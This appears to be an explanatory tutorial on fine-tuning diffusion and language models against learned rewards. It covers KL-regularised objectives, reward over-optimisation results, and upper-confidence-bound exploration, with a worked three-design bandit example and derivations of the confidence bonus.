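# Optimistic exploration with confidence sets when fine-tuning generative models on a learned reward

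## What is being fine-tuned, and where does the reward come from?

A generative model is a program that produces new samples, such as images, protein sequences or passages of text, that resemble its training data. Developers often also want the samples to have a particular quality, such as images that people like, proteins that glow brightly or answers that help. One way to achieve this is to fine-tune a pretrained model, which here means adjusting it further so that its samples score highly on a numerical reward. Often nobody can write that reward down as a formula, so developers collect scores for a limited number of samples and fit a second model, the learned reward, to predict the score of any new sample.

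Optimistic exploration with confidence sets makes good use of a limited number of reward scores. The methods keep all the reward functions that still fit the data (the confidence set) and try whatever would be best if the most favourable of them were true (optimism). Scoring the results then rules out some of the functions. The idea comes from the study of bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees only that option's reward.

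### Generative models as policies

A diffusion model makes a sample by starting from random noise and removing the noise gradually. Training runs the other way: developers add noise to real data a little at a time until nothing recognisable remains, and train a neural network to estimate the noise in a corrupted example. As the steps become smaller and more numerous, the chain of steps turns into a stochastic differential equation, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, write the generating direction as

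dxₜ = f(t, xₜ) dt + σ(t) dwₜ, with x₀ drawn from ν.

Time t runs from 0 to T. The state xₜ is the unfinished sample at time t, which for an image is a large array of numbers. It starts as x₀, a draw from a simple noise distribution ν, and ends as x_T, the finished sample. The function f is the drift, the direction and speed in which the model pushes the state at that moment. The diffusion coefficient σ(t) sets how much fresh randomness enters, and wₜ is Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of continuous random jitter. A computer follows the equation in short steps of length Δ: it adds f(t, xₜ)Δ to the current state, then adds Gaussian noise of size σ(t)√Δ. (Many papers run the clock backwards, with noise at T and the sample at 0.)

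The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats each of these steps as a decision in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to earn reward. The state is the partly denoised sample, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner one. The policy is the rule that picks the action, and a rollout is a full run from noise to finished sample. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the finished sample receives its score. Fine-tuning changes the drift and sometimes the starting distribution ν, but not σ.

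A language model is more obviously a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the state, draws one and appends it to the text, until it draws a token that marks the end. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a common simplification that treats the whole completion as a single action, since only the finished text is scored.

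The two kinds of model overlap. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes diffusion models for text and molecular graphs, in which random jumps between symbols replace the continuous equation. For the mathematics below, a more important difference is how hard it is to compute the probability of an output. This is easy for a language model, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. The probability that a diffusion model produces a given image is a sum over every noisy path that could have led to it, which is infeasible to compute.

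### The objective and its solution

Suppose for now that the reward r(x) of every sample x is known. Maximising its average and nothing else would push the model towards a handful of top-scoring outputs, at the expense of variety and realism. The standard remedy is to charge the model for moving away from the reference model, meaning the pretrained model from which fine-tuning starts. Write p for the distribution of the fine-tuned model's outputs and p_ref for that of the reference model. The objective is then to choose p so as to maximise

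E[r(x)] − α KL(p ‖ p_ref),

where E is the average over samples x drawn from p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ p_ref), is the average of log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) over the same samples. It is zero when the two distributions agree, grows as p puts weight on outputs that the reference model rarely produces, and becomes infinite if p puts weight on outputs that the reference model never produces. The positive number α sets the price. For a language model, everything is conditional on the prompt.

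In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) still start from this objective for image generators, then add their own terms. Lambert builds the account of language models around the same objective. Both write β instead of α.

The best possible p has a closed form:

p_opt(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z,

where Z is the sum (or integral) of p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/α) over all x, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Write r(x) as α log exp(r(x)/α), merge the logarithms, and the objective becomes α log Z − α KL(p ‖ p_opt). The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when p equals p_opt.

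Fine-tuning reweights the reference model. If the reference model produces two samples equally often and one scores a point higher, the ideal fine-tuned model produces the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as often as the other when α = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when α = 0.1. A sample that the reference model never produces keeps probability zero, however high its reward. Uehara and colleagues rely on this property because natural images and workable proteins occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel arrays and all amino-acid strings, and the penalty keeps the search inside that part.

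We can't compute p_ref(x) for a diffusion model, so the penalty usually applies to the whole path from noise to sample. It adds up the squared difference between the new and old drifts, divided by 2σ(t)², over the path, and includes a term for any change to the starting distribution. This path penalty is never smaller than the penalty on finished outputs. Uehara and colleagues prove that optimising with either penalty gives the same output distribution, provided that fine-tuning can also adjust the distribution of the starting noise. If that distribution is held fixed, the results can differ, and *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) lists this "initial value function bias" among the drawbacks of penalising paths. The penalty is simpler for language models. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual implementation applies the reward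 at the end of the text and a penalty at each token, equal to α times the difference between the token's new and old log-probabilities.

### Three things called "the reward"

So far we have taken r as given. In practice, people use "reward" to mean what they want, what a label source returns, and what a learned reward predicts.

The qualities people want in a sample rarely come with a numerical score, so a label source (a person, a laboratory test or a scoring program) has to supply one. Uehara and colleagues model the label for a sample x as y = r(x) + ε, where r(x) is the source's underlying score and ε is random error, which is why two runs of the same assay give different readings. The learned reward, r̂(x), is a function fitted to the labels collected so far, typically by minimizing the sum of squared differences between r̂(x) and y. Each label takes time or money to obtain, so only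 r̂ is practical to evaluate at every step of fine-tuning.

Uehara and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, a text-to-image model, to produce images that viewers find beautiful. The labels came from the LAION Aesthetics Predictor V2, a small network that uses image features from OpenAI's CLIP model and was trained on data that included more than 400,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. The learned reward was a separate model, fitted to the predictor's scores for 15,360 generated images over four rounds. When the labels come directly from people, they are scarce because taste is subjective and a person has to look at every image.

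Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label for text costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. If image ratings cost a dollar each, those four rounds would cost about $15,000. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Buying more labels averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias.

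The same paper's protein example uses green fluorescent protein, a chain of 237 amino acids. With 20 possibilities at each position, there are roughly 10³⁰⁸ such chains. A biologist wants a bright protein that works where it is needed. Labels would normally come from a laboratory, and they are scarce because someone has to make each candidate and measure its glow. Uehara and colleagues instead trained a model on an existing dataset of measured variants and treated its output as the true fluorescence. They allowed each method 2,000 of these labels, the only ones available for training the learned reward.

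In both experiments, the "true" reward r was itself a fitted model. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, since the same model scores all of them and runs are easy to repeat. But the results only show how well a method raises that model's score, not whether viewers or biologists would be pleased with the outputs. Confidence sets have the same limit because they describe uncertainty about r given the labels. More labels can bring the estimate r̂ closer to r, even if r differs from what people want.

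When a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics and coding questions, developers can score every sample directly and don't need a learned reward. Lambert treats fine-tuning on these scores as a separate stage of language model training.

### Collecting labels during fine-tuning

When r is unknown but the label source remains available, fine-tuning can proceed as a loop:

1. Generate a batch of samples with the current model.
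2. Send the batch to the label source.
3. Refit the learned reward to all the labels so far.
4. Update the generative model against the refitted reward, with the KL penalty, and start again.

Biologists call this arrangement "lab in the loop". The last step uses no new labels, so the model can test many thousands of trial samples against r̂ using only computing time. The tutorial by Uehara and colleagues contrasts this with the usual online form of PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, which feeds the labels straight into the model update and so needs new labels whenever it needs new samples.

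There may be only a few rounds of labelling. The protein experiment had four, with 500 labels in each. Similarly, Lambert describes a typical commercial contract for human preference data as weekly deliveries over six weeks, with the first weeks mostly spent on calibration. A batch from which the developers learn little wastes time as well as money.

The alternative is to fine-tune on a fixed dataset. The developers collect all their labels at the start, for instance on samples from the pretrained model, fit r̂ once and optimise against it. This is simpler, and it is the only choice when the only data are old measurements. But a pretrained model seldom produces the exceptional samples the developers want, so few of the labels used to fit r̂ cover them, even though fine-tuning pushes the model towards them. If r̂ overestimates their reward, no later label will reveal the error, and fine-tuning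 can lead to over-optimisation, where the predicted score rises while real quality stalls or falls.

The loop corrects overestimates of the reward, at least in part. If r̂ is too high for some type of sample, the updated model produces more of that type, the new labels are lower than r̂ predicted, and the next fit lowers the estimate. But underestimates can persist, because if r̂ is too low for an excellent type of sample, the model stops producing it and no labels arrive to correct the estimate.

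Every batch therefore involves a choice between exploiting, by labelling samples that r̂ already rates highly, and exploring, by labelling samples whose reward is still uncertain. A method that only exploits can settle on a mediocre type of sample and never find a better one, while a method that only explores uses many of its labels on poor samples. Optimistic methods combine the two in one score, which in the simplest case is the predicted reward plus a bonus that grows with its uncertainty.

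## Why does maximising a fitted reward model go wrong?

The simplest way to use a learned reward is to take the least-squares fit r̂ from a class F of candidate functions, such as those a given neural network can represent, and then fine-tune the generative model to maximise r̂. The fit gives only one number for each sample, so fine-tuning treats a prediction based on four labels the same as one based on a hundred.

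Some predictions are too high and others too low, and maximising favours the ones that are too high. Suppose 1,000 samples all have the same true reward, and r̂ predicts it with a normally distributed error that has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The predictions are right on average, but the highest is about 0.32 too high, because the largest of 1,000 normal draws typically lies 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. With a million samples, the highest prediction is about 0.49 too high.

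Usually the true rewards differ too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculated how much of a predicted gain is then real. Write e for the error r̂ − r. If rewards and errors are independent and normal, and the errors average zero, a sample that r̂ places g above the average really lies above it by

g × Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(e))

on average. With equal variances, half of the predicted gain is real. Errors of this kind shrink the gain but can't make true quality fall, because a higher prediction still means a higher expected reward.

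Quality falls only if the errors get worse as fine-tuning proceeds. They often do, because fine-tuning moves the generative model's outputs away from the labelled samples, so r̂ has to extrapolate. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the fitted model may reward length itself, and fine-tuning then lengthens answers well past the point where it helps.

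The location of a reward model's errors matters more than their average size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every reward does no harm, because the ranking of the samples stays the same. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines a reward that is correct except that it reverses the order of the very best answers, which are the ones maximising leads towards. Results looked acceptable while the fine-tuned model stayed close to the reference model, but collapsed as it moved further away.

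### Three designs

A small example shows what happens with and without new labels. Suppose a laboratory can make three protein designs and has these measurements:

| Design | Labels so far | Mean label | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| C | 4 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

If the designs are unrelated, the least-squares prediction for each is the mean of its labels. The errors for B and C could plausibly arise by chance. If labels have a standard deviation of 0.4 around the true value, the mean of four labels has a standard error of 0.2, so the prediction for B is one standard error too high and the prediction for C is 1.75 standard errors too low. The standard error for A is only 0.04.

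If the laboratory fits the reward model once and maximises it, it chooses B. It expects 0.70 but gets 0.50, which is less than it would have got from A, the design it already knew well.

Now suppose the laboratory keeps labelling whichever design has the highest prediction and refits after each label. This is greedy refitting. It starts with B, and if the new labels average 0.50, the mean for B after n of them is

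(4 × 0.70 + 0.50n) / (4 + n).

This reaches 0.60 at n = 4 and drops to 0.59 at n = 5, so the laboratory switches to A after about five new labels. It stays with A because labels for A keep averaging 0.60. Nobody measures C again, so the prediction for C remains 0.45 and the laboratory never finds out that C is the best of the three.

Plain maximising can therefore fail by choosing an option whose reward is overestimated, or by leaving one whose reward is underestimated untested. Greedy refitting corrects only the overestimate, which causes less regret here. Over the next 100 labels, the five used on B each fall 0.30 short of C, for a total regret of 1.5. The 95 used on A each fall 0.20 short, for a total of 19, and this regret keeps growing for as long as the laboratory continues. The next section adds an uncertainty bonus to the same numbers to remedy the neglect of C.

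Real generative models get stuck a little less easily than this. The designs are related, so a label for one shifts the predictions for others like it. A model fine-tuned with a KL penalty also samples at random, so it still produces C now and then. If the reference model produces A and C equally often, the closed-form solution from the previous section makes A about 4.5 times as common as C when α = 0.1. At α = 0.01 the ratio is more than three million, so the model almost never explores C by accident.

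### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters would take a great many labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used this model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these comparisons, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised GPT-3-style language models against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

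In both cases the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the initial one. The gold score, measured from its starting level, closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants fitted to each experiment, and this α is not the weight on the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Beyond that, it would fall below the starting level, and the optimised model would be worse than the one the developers started with.

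Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less steeply. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

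Those models are now several generations old, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found the same pattern with small open models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. After a single round of fitting, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Image generators behave similarly. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a held-out preference score first rose along with the learned reward, then stalled or fell. The learned reward gave higher scores to pictures of people, and the fine-tuned generator began to add human figures that were not in the prompt and drifted towards an anime style.

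Wolf and colleagues then tested greedy refitting. They ran the labelling loop for four rounds, with the gold model supplying the comparisons. The collapse at high divergence disappeared. The best results came from fitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds together and restarting the language model from its original state each round. When they continued from the previous round's language model, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. Even with the best choices, the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained.

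So refitting works much as it did for design B. It is harder to judge whether the levelling-off reflects neglected answers like design C, because Wolf and colleagues did not compare greedy refitting with a method that explores, and diminishing returns would produce a plateau anyway. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from their formula. Under simplifying assumptions, spreading the same distance d over k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score, so going from four rounds to eight adds only half as much as going from one to four.

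How much can more labels buy? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt. The reason for the second term is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and there is no reason to expect any other answer to be better than average. The best that anyone can do is pick the top answer among those compared, and the maximum of N normal draws grows only like σ√(2 log N).

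When labels are the bottleneck, doubling the gain therefore requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power. Moving further from the reference model than the log M limit brings no extra gain and risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the best gold score followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and √M much worse, at 0.803, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

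The proof assumes that the developers choose all the pairs in advance, knowing nothing about the rewards. A labelling loop breaks this assumption, because earlier labels determine which samples get labelled next. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work. In that case, a good rule for choosing samples could reduce the number of labels needed.

### Training on the label source itself

Over-optimisation also occurs without a fitted reward. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 directly on the LAION aesthetic score, using the names of 45 animals as prompts. Uehara and colleagues used the same aesthetic predictor as the source of labels in their experiments.

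Kang and colleagues compared their method, SQDF, with three existing ones. Two of these, ReFL and DRaFT, use the gradient of the aesthetic score, which indicates how to change each image to raise the score. The third, DDPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that needs only the score. ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores, but their images stopped matching the prompts and came to resemble one another. In the examples from DRaFT, the animals turn into abstract textures with nearly the same background. DDPO never reached a comparable aesthetic score.

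Kang and colleagues show these comparisons as curves, but they give numbers for a larger model, SDXL. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, gives numbers for Stable Diffusion v1.5 from a very similar experiment. That experiment includes another reinforcement-learning method, TDPO, and the team's own method, DAV. In the table, ImageReward is a learned score for how well an image suits its prompt, and LPIPS distance measures how different the generated images look from one another. Higher is better for both.

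| Base model | Fine-tuning method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | None | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | TDPO | 6.78 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| SDXL | None | 5.45 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
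| SDXL | DRaFT | 7.18 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| SDXL | SQDF | 7.86 | 1.21 | 0.51 |

The figures for DDPO and DRaFT on the smaller model, if anything, overstate how well these methods perform, because Lee and colleagues took them from the last checkpoint before what they judged to be over-optimisation. The ImageReward scores also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.01 for DDPO and 0.64 for DRaFT. On SDXL, DRaFT reduced diversity but not prompt alignment.

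DAV and SQDF reached higher aesthetic scores without losing prompt alignment, so the damage depends on the optimiser as well as the reward. SQDF penalises departures from the reference model at every denoising step and gives less weight to the early, noisy steps. On Stable Diffusion v1.5 it reached an aesthetic score of 7.87 with an ImageReward of 1.14. Diversity still fell under both methods. A KL penalty is also not enough by itself. In a separate test limited to 15,360 aesthetic scores, Kang and colleagues trained a model with PPO and a KL penalty, and its ImageReward averaged −1.35 on animals outside the training set, though results varied widely between runs.

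A score that takes the prompt into account can fail too. Kang and colleagues also trained on HPSv2, a model of human preferences between images made for the same prompt. ReFL reached a higher HPSv2 score than SQDF, but its images followed the prompts less consistently. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the score from a later version, HPS v2.1, rose while other measures and the visible quality of the images got worse. For language models, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubrics (lists of grading criteria) instead of a learned reward. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

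In the aesthetic experiments, r̂ and r are the same function, so there is no fitting error to exploit. But the score omits things that people care about. It depends only on the individual image, so it doesn't penalise an image for ignoring its prompt or a set of images for all looking alike.

Over-optimisation therefore has two causes, which Gao and colleagues also distinguish. One is too little data about the label source, as with designs B and C. The other is a label source that measures the wrong thing. Collecting more labels fixes only the first problem. The second can occur even with human labels, because people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted.

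Which source is to blame can depend on what one treats as the true reward. The aesthetic predictor is itself fitted to human ratings, so some of its faults come from too few ratings. But even a perfect predictor of how beautiful people find an image would not measure whether the image follows the prompt.

Developers can test for this by labelling samples from the fine-tuned model. If r̂ rates those samples well above their new labels, developers need more data in that region. If the predictions and labels agree but the samples are still poor, they need a different label source.

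## How does an upper confidence bound decide what to try?

The laboratory in the last section neglected design C because the fitted reward model gave only a single estimate for it, 0.45, with no indication that the estimate was based on four noisy labels. An upper confidence bound accounts for this uncertainty. It is the highest reward a sample could plausibly have, given the labels so far. An optimistic learner tries the sample with the highest upper confidence bound.

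### The set of functions that still fit

To say what counts as plausible, let L(f) be the sum of squared differences between the predictions of a function f and the labels. The least-squares fit r̂ has the smallest loss of any function in the class F. The confidence set contains every function in F for which

L(f) ≤ L(r̂) + β.

*Sample and Computationally Efficient Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds this set for the reward and a matching one for the dynamics, which the next section covers. β sets how much worse than the best fit a function can be and still stay in the set. (This β is unrelated to the one in the over-optimisation curves.) When β is zero, only the best fit remains and the learner is greedy. As labels arrive, functions that predict them badly build up loss and drop out of the set.

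Nobody can list all the functions in such a set for a neural network, but for a linear model there is an exact formula. Suppose f(x) = θᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is a list of d numbers that describe the sample x, known as its features, and θ is a list of d weights. Collect the features of the n labelled samples in the matrix

Σ = λI + φ(x₁)φ(x₁)ᵀ + … + φ(xₙ)φ(xₙ)ᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. The term λI corresponds to adding a penalty λ|θ|² to the loss, and it ensures that Σ has an inverse.

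The penalised loss is a quadratic function of θ with its minimum at the fitted weights θ̂, so changing the weights from θ̂ to θ̂ + u raises it by uᵀΣu. The confidence set therefore consists of all weights θ̂ + u with uᵀΣu ≤ β, which form an ellipsoid centred on θ̂. The ellipsoid is longer in directions that the labelled samples cover less well.

The highest prediction for x is the maximum of θ̂ᵀφ + uᵀφ over this ellipsoid. The first term is fixed. For the other, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

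uᵀφ = (Σ^½u)ᵀ(Σ^−½φ) ≤ √(uᵀΣu) · √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) ≤ √β · √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ),

and the choice u = √β Σ⁻¹φ / √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) reaches this limit. So the upper confidence bound is

U(x) = r̂(x) + √β · √(φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x)).

The quantity φᵀΣ⁻¹φ measures how poorly the labels cover x. It is close to zero if the data include many samples with similar features and can be as large as |φ|²/λ if they include none. The factor √β converts this into an amount of reward. Picking the sample that is best under the most favourable function in the set therefore means picking the one with the highest fitted reward plus a bonus.

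The two rules match exactly when the learner picks a single sample, but they differ slightly when a generative model produces a distribution of samples. Suppose a model produces two samples equally often, and their features are exact opposites. A linear function that raises the prediction for one lowers it for the other by the same amount, so no single function in the set can raise the average. Giving each sample its own bonus does raise the average, because both bonuses are positive. Separate bonuses never add up to less than the shared one. Uehara and colleagues add a separate bonus to each sample, while Zhao and colleagues choose one favourable reward function for the whole policy.

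### The three designs with a bonus

If the three protein designs are unrelated, each design's feature vector has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. With λ close to zero, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is then about 1/n, where n is the number of labels for that design. Taking β = 1 gives a bonus of about 1/√n.

| Design | Labels so far | Mean label | Bonus | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
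| B | 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 4 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The laboratory starts with B, as it did under greedy refitting. If the new labels for B average 0.50, four of them lower its score to 0.954, still slightly above C's. A fifth lowers it to 0.922, below C's, and the laboratory switches to C. New labels for C average 0.80, so four of them raise its mean from 0.45 to 0.625. That is already higher than the means for A and B, and the laboratory has found the best design.

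The laboratory then labels C almost every time. As C's bonus shrinks, its score occasionally falls below B's, and B gets one more label. Of the 100 new labels, 93 go to C, seven to B and none to A. The total regret is 2.1, compared with 20.5 for greedy refitting.

The bonus has to be large enough. With a bonus of 0.25/√n, C would score 0.575, and the laboratory would never try it because A's mean is 0.60 even without a bonus. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) describes a classic algorithm for unrelated options that avoids this by making the bonus proportional to √(log t / n), where t is the total number of labels across all options. The bonus of a neglected option then grows slowly until the learner tries it again.

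### What sets β

The confidence set has to contain the true reward function, or the upper bound may be too low. In the example it does, because the true function's loss exceeds that of the best fit by less than the allowance of 1. The excess is 4 × 0.20² for B plus 4 × 0.35² for C, or 0.65 in total.

In general, the true function drops out if the noise in the labels happens to make some wrong function fit much better. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* contains a proof that this is rare. Take any one wrong function, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. The probability that the loss of this function ever falls more than 4σ² log(1/δ) below that of the true function is at most δ. If the class contains |F| functions, dividing the permitted failure probability among them shows that

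β = 4σ² log(|F|/δ)

is large enough. With σ = 0.4, a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, β is about 10.8. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 0.44.

Linear models and neural networks contain infinitely many functions, so the proofs use a covering number instead. This is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is close to at least one of them. Zhao and colleagues set β in proportion to the logarithm of the covering number plus terms for the number of labels and the failure probability. For a linear model, β then grows roughly like d log(n/δ). A more flexible class needs a larger β because it can fit the noise in more ways.

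Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, give a more precise value for linear models:

√β = σ √(2 log(√(det Σ / det λI) / δ)) + S√λ,

where det is the determinant and S is an upper limit on the length of the true weight vector. For the three designs, with rewards known to lie between 0 and 1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this gives √β ≈ 3.2. The example used 1. The guaranteed value is so cautious because it covers every design in every round at once. Developers often choose the multiplier by trial instead, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

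### Why the errors don't last

Let x* be the best sample and x the one that the optimistic learner tries. As long as the true reward function r is in the confidence set,

r(x*) ≤ U(x*) ≤ U(x).

The first inequality holds because U is an upper bound, and the second because the learner picks the sample with the highest U. Subtracting r(x) shows that the regret from trying x is at most U(x) − r(x), which is at most twice the bonus for x.

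This bounds the regret by the learner's uncertainty about the sample it tries. The bound doesn't depend on how much the learner knows about x*, which it may never have seen. So a choice can be very bad only if its bonus was large, in which case the new label is informative. An optimistic choice either turns out well or yields data that correct the error, as the five labels for B did.

Greedy refitting lacks this protection. Once the laboratory settles on A, its regret per label does not fall, even as its uncertainty about A shrinks towards zero.

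We can turn this argument into a rate if we know how quickly the bonuses shrink. For linear models, this follows from the elliptical potential lemma, which *Spectral bandits* (2026) restates from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. We write wₖ for √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) at the sample tried in round k, before its label arrives, so the bonus is √β wₖ. We assume that every feature vector has length at most 1 and that λ = 1.

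Adding the new sample to Σ multiplies the determinant of Σ by exactly 1 + wₖ². After K rounds,

(1 + w₁²)(1 + w₂²) … (1 + w_K²) = det Σ.

The determinant can't grow very fast. The K samples add at most K to the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ, and for a given sum the determinant is largest when the growth is spread evenly over all d directions. So det Σ is at most (1 + K/d)^d. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that z ≤ 2 log(1 + z) for z between 0 and 1, gives

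w₁² + w₂² + … + w_K² ≤ 2d log(1 + K/d).

The volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to 1/√(det Σ). Each sample with a large bonus shrinks this volume sharply, which can happen only a limited number of times.

The average of the wₖ can't exceed the square root of the average of their squares, so it is at most

√(2d log(1 + K/d) / K).

This limit shrinks roughly as 1/√K. With ten features, it falls from 0.69 after 100 rounds to 0.12 after 10,000, a factor of about six rather than the ten that 1/√K alone would give, because of the logarithm. Since √β grows roughly like √d, the average regret falls like d/√K, apart from logarithmic factors. Uehara and colleagues prove a guarantee of this order for diffusion models with a linear reward.

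The lemma holds for any sequence of samples, including one that a greedy learner picks. It shows only that uncertainty about the samples tried must shrink. Linking that uncertainty to regret requires optimism.

The limit depends on the number of features, not the number of possible samples. This is essential for generative models, because an algorithm that treats options as unrelated has to try each one at least once, which is impossible with 10³⁰⁸ possible proteins. When proteins share features, a label for one also narrows the predictions for others. Optimism can't help when labels carry no information about other options. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* gives an extreme case, in which one unknown point between 0 and 1 has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. Every algorithm does as badly as possible there, because each failed attempt rules out only one of infinitely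 many points.

### A faster rate under a KL penalty

The 1/√K rate applies to a learner that looks for the single best sample. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty instead targets a distribution, the reweighted version of the reference model from the first section. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, study a learner that samples from this distribution, with the upper confidence bound U(x) in place of the true reward. They measure regret as the shortfall in the penalised objective.

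That objective is smooth around its maximum. A small error in the reward shifts the distribution slightly, and the loss in value is proportional to the square of the error. The total regret therefore depends on the sum of the squared bonuses, which grows only like log K by the elliptical potential lemma. For a fixed penalty weight α, the average regret then falls like (log K)/K instead of 1/√K, apart from further logarithmic factors in β.

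However, this faster limit is multiplied by 1/α, so it is of little use when the penalty is weak. In Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh's simplified comparison, which leaves out constants, the faster limit becomes the lower of the two after about 650 rounds when α = 0.1 and about 117,000 when α = 0.01. For scale, Uehara and colleagues had 15,360 labels for their images.

### Estimating the bonus for a neural network

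Learned rewards for images, proteins and text are usually neural networks. The ellipsoid and the bonus formula are not exact for neural networks, so developers use several approximations.

The simplest way to get the bonus from a neural network is to treat it as a linear model on its last hidden layer. The network turns a sample into a list of numbers in that layer, then takes a weighted sum of them to get the reward. Using those numbers as φ(x) in the formula above gives the bonus, and Uehara and colleagues recommend this for their linear version. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to language models. The labels are comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so the method replaces φ with the difference between the two answers' features. It then requests a label for the prompt and pair of answers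 with the greatest uncertainty. This is pure exploration, because the predicted reward doesn't affect the choice.

An example from that paper shows what the bonus can detect. Suppose the difference between a good and a bad answer lies along a single feature for every prompt but one, and mostly along a second feature for the remaining prompt. If developers draw prompts at random from a large pool, they will probably miss the unusual one. The fitted reward then ranks that prompt's two answers in the wrong order, however many ordinary prompts the developers label. The uncertainty for the unusual prompt stays high because none of the labels cover the second feature, so a learner that uses uncertainty to choose prompts would select it.

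The method depends on the features. If the network maps an unfamiliar sample to nearly the same numbers as a familiar one, the formula gives it a small bonus, as if it were well understood. The real reward may also depend on something that no weighted sum of these features can express. More labels would then shrink the ellipsoid around weights that give the wrong reward. When developers retrain the whole network after each round, the features change, so the proof for fixed features no longer applies.

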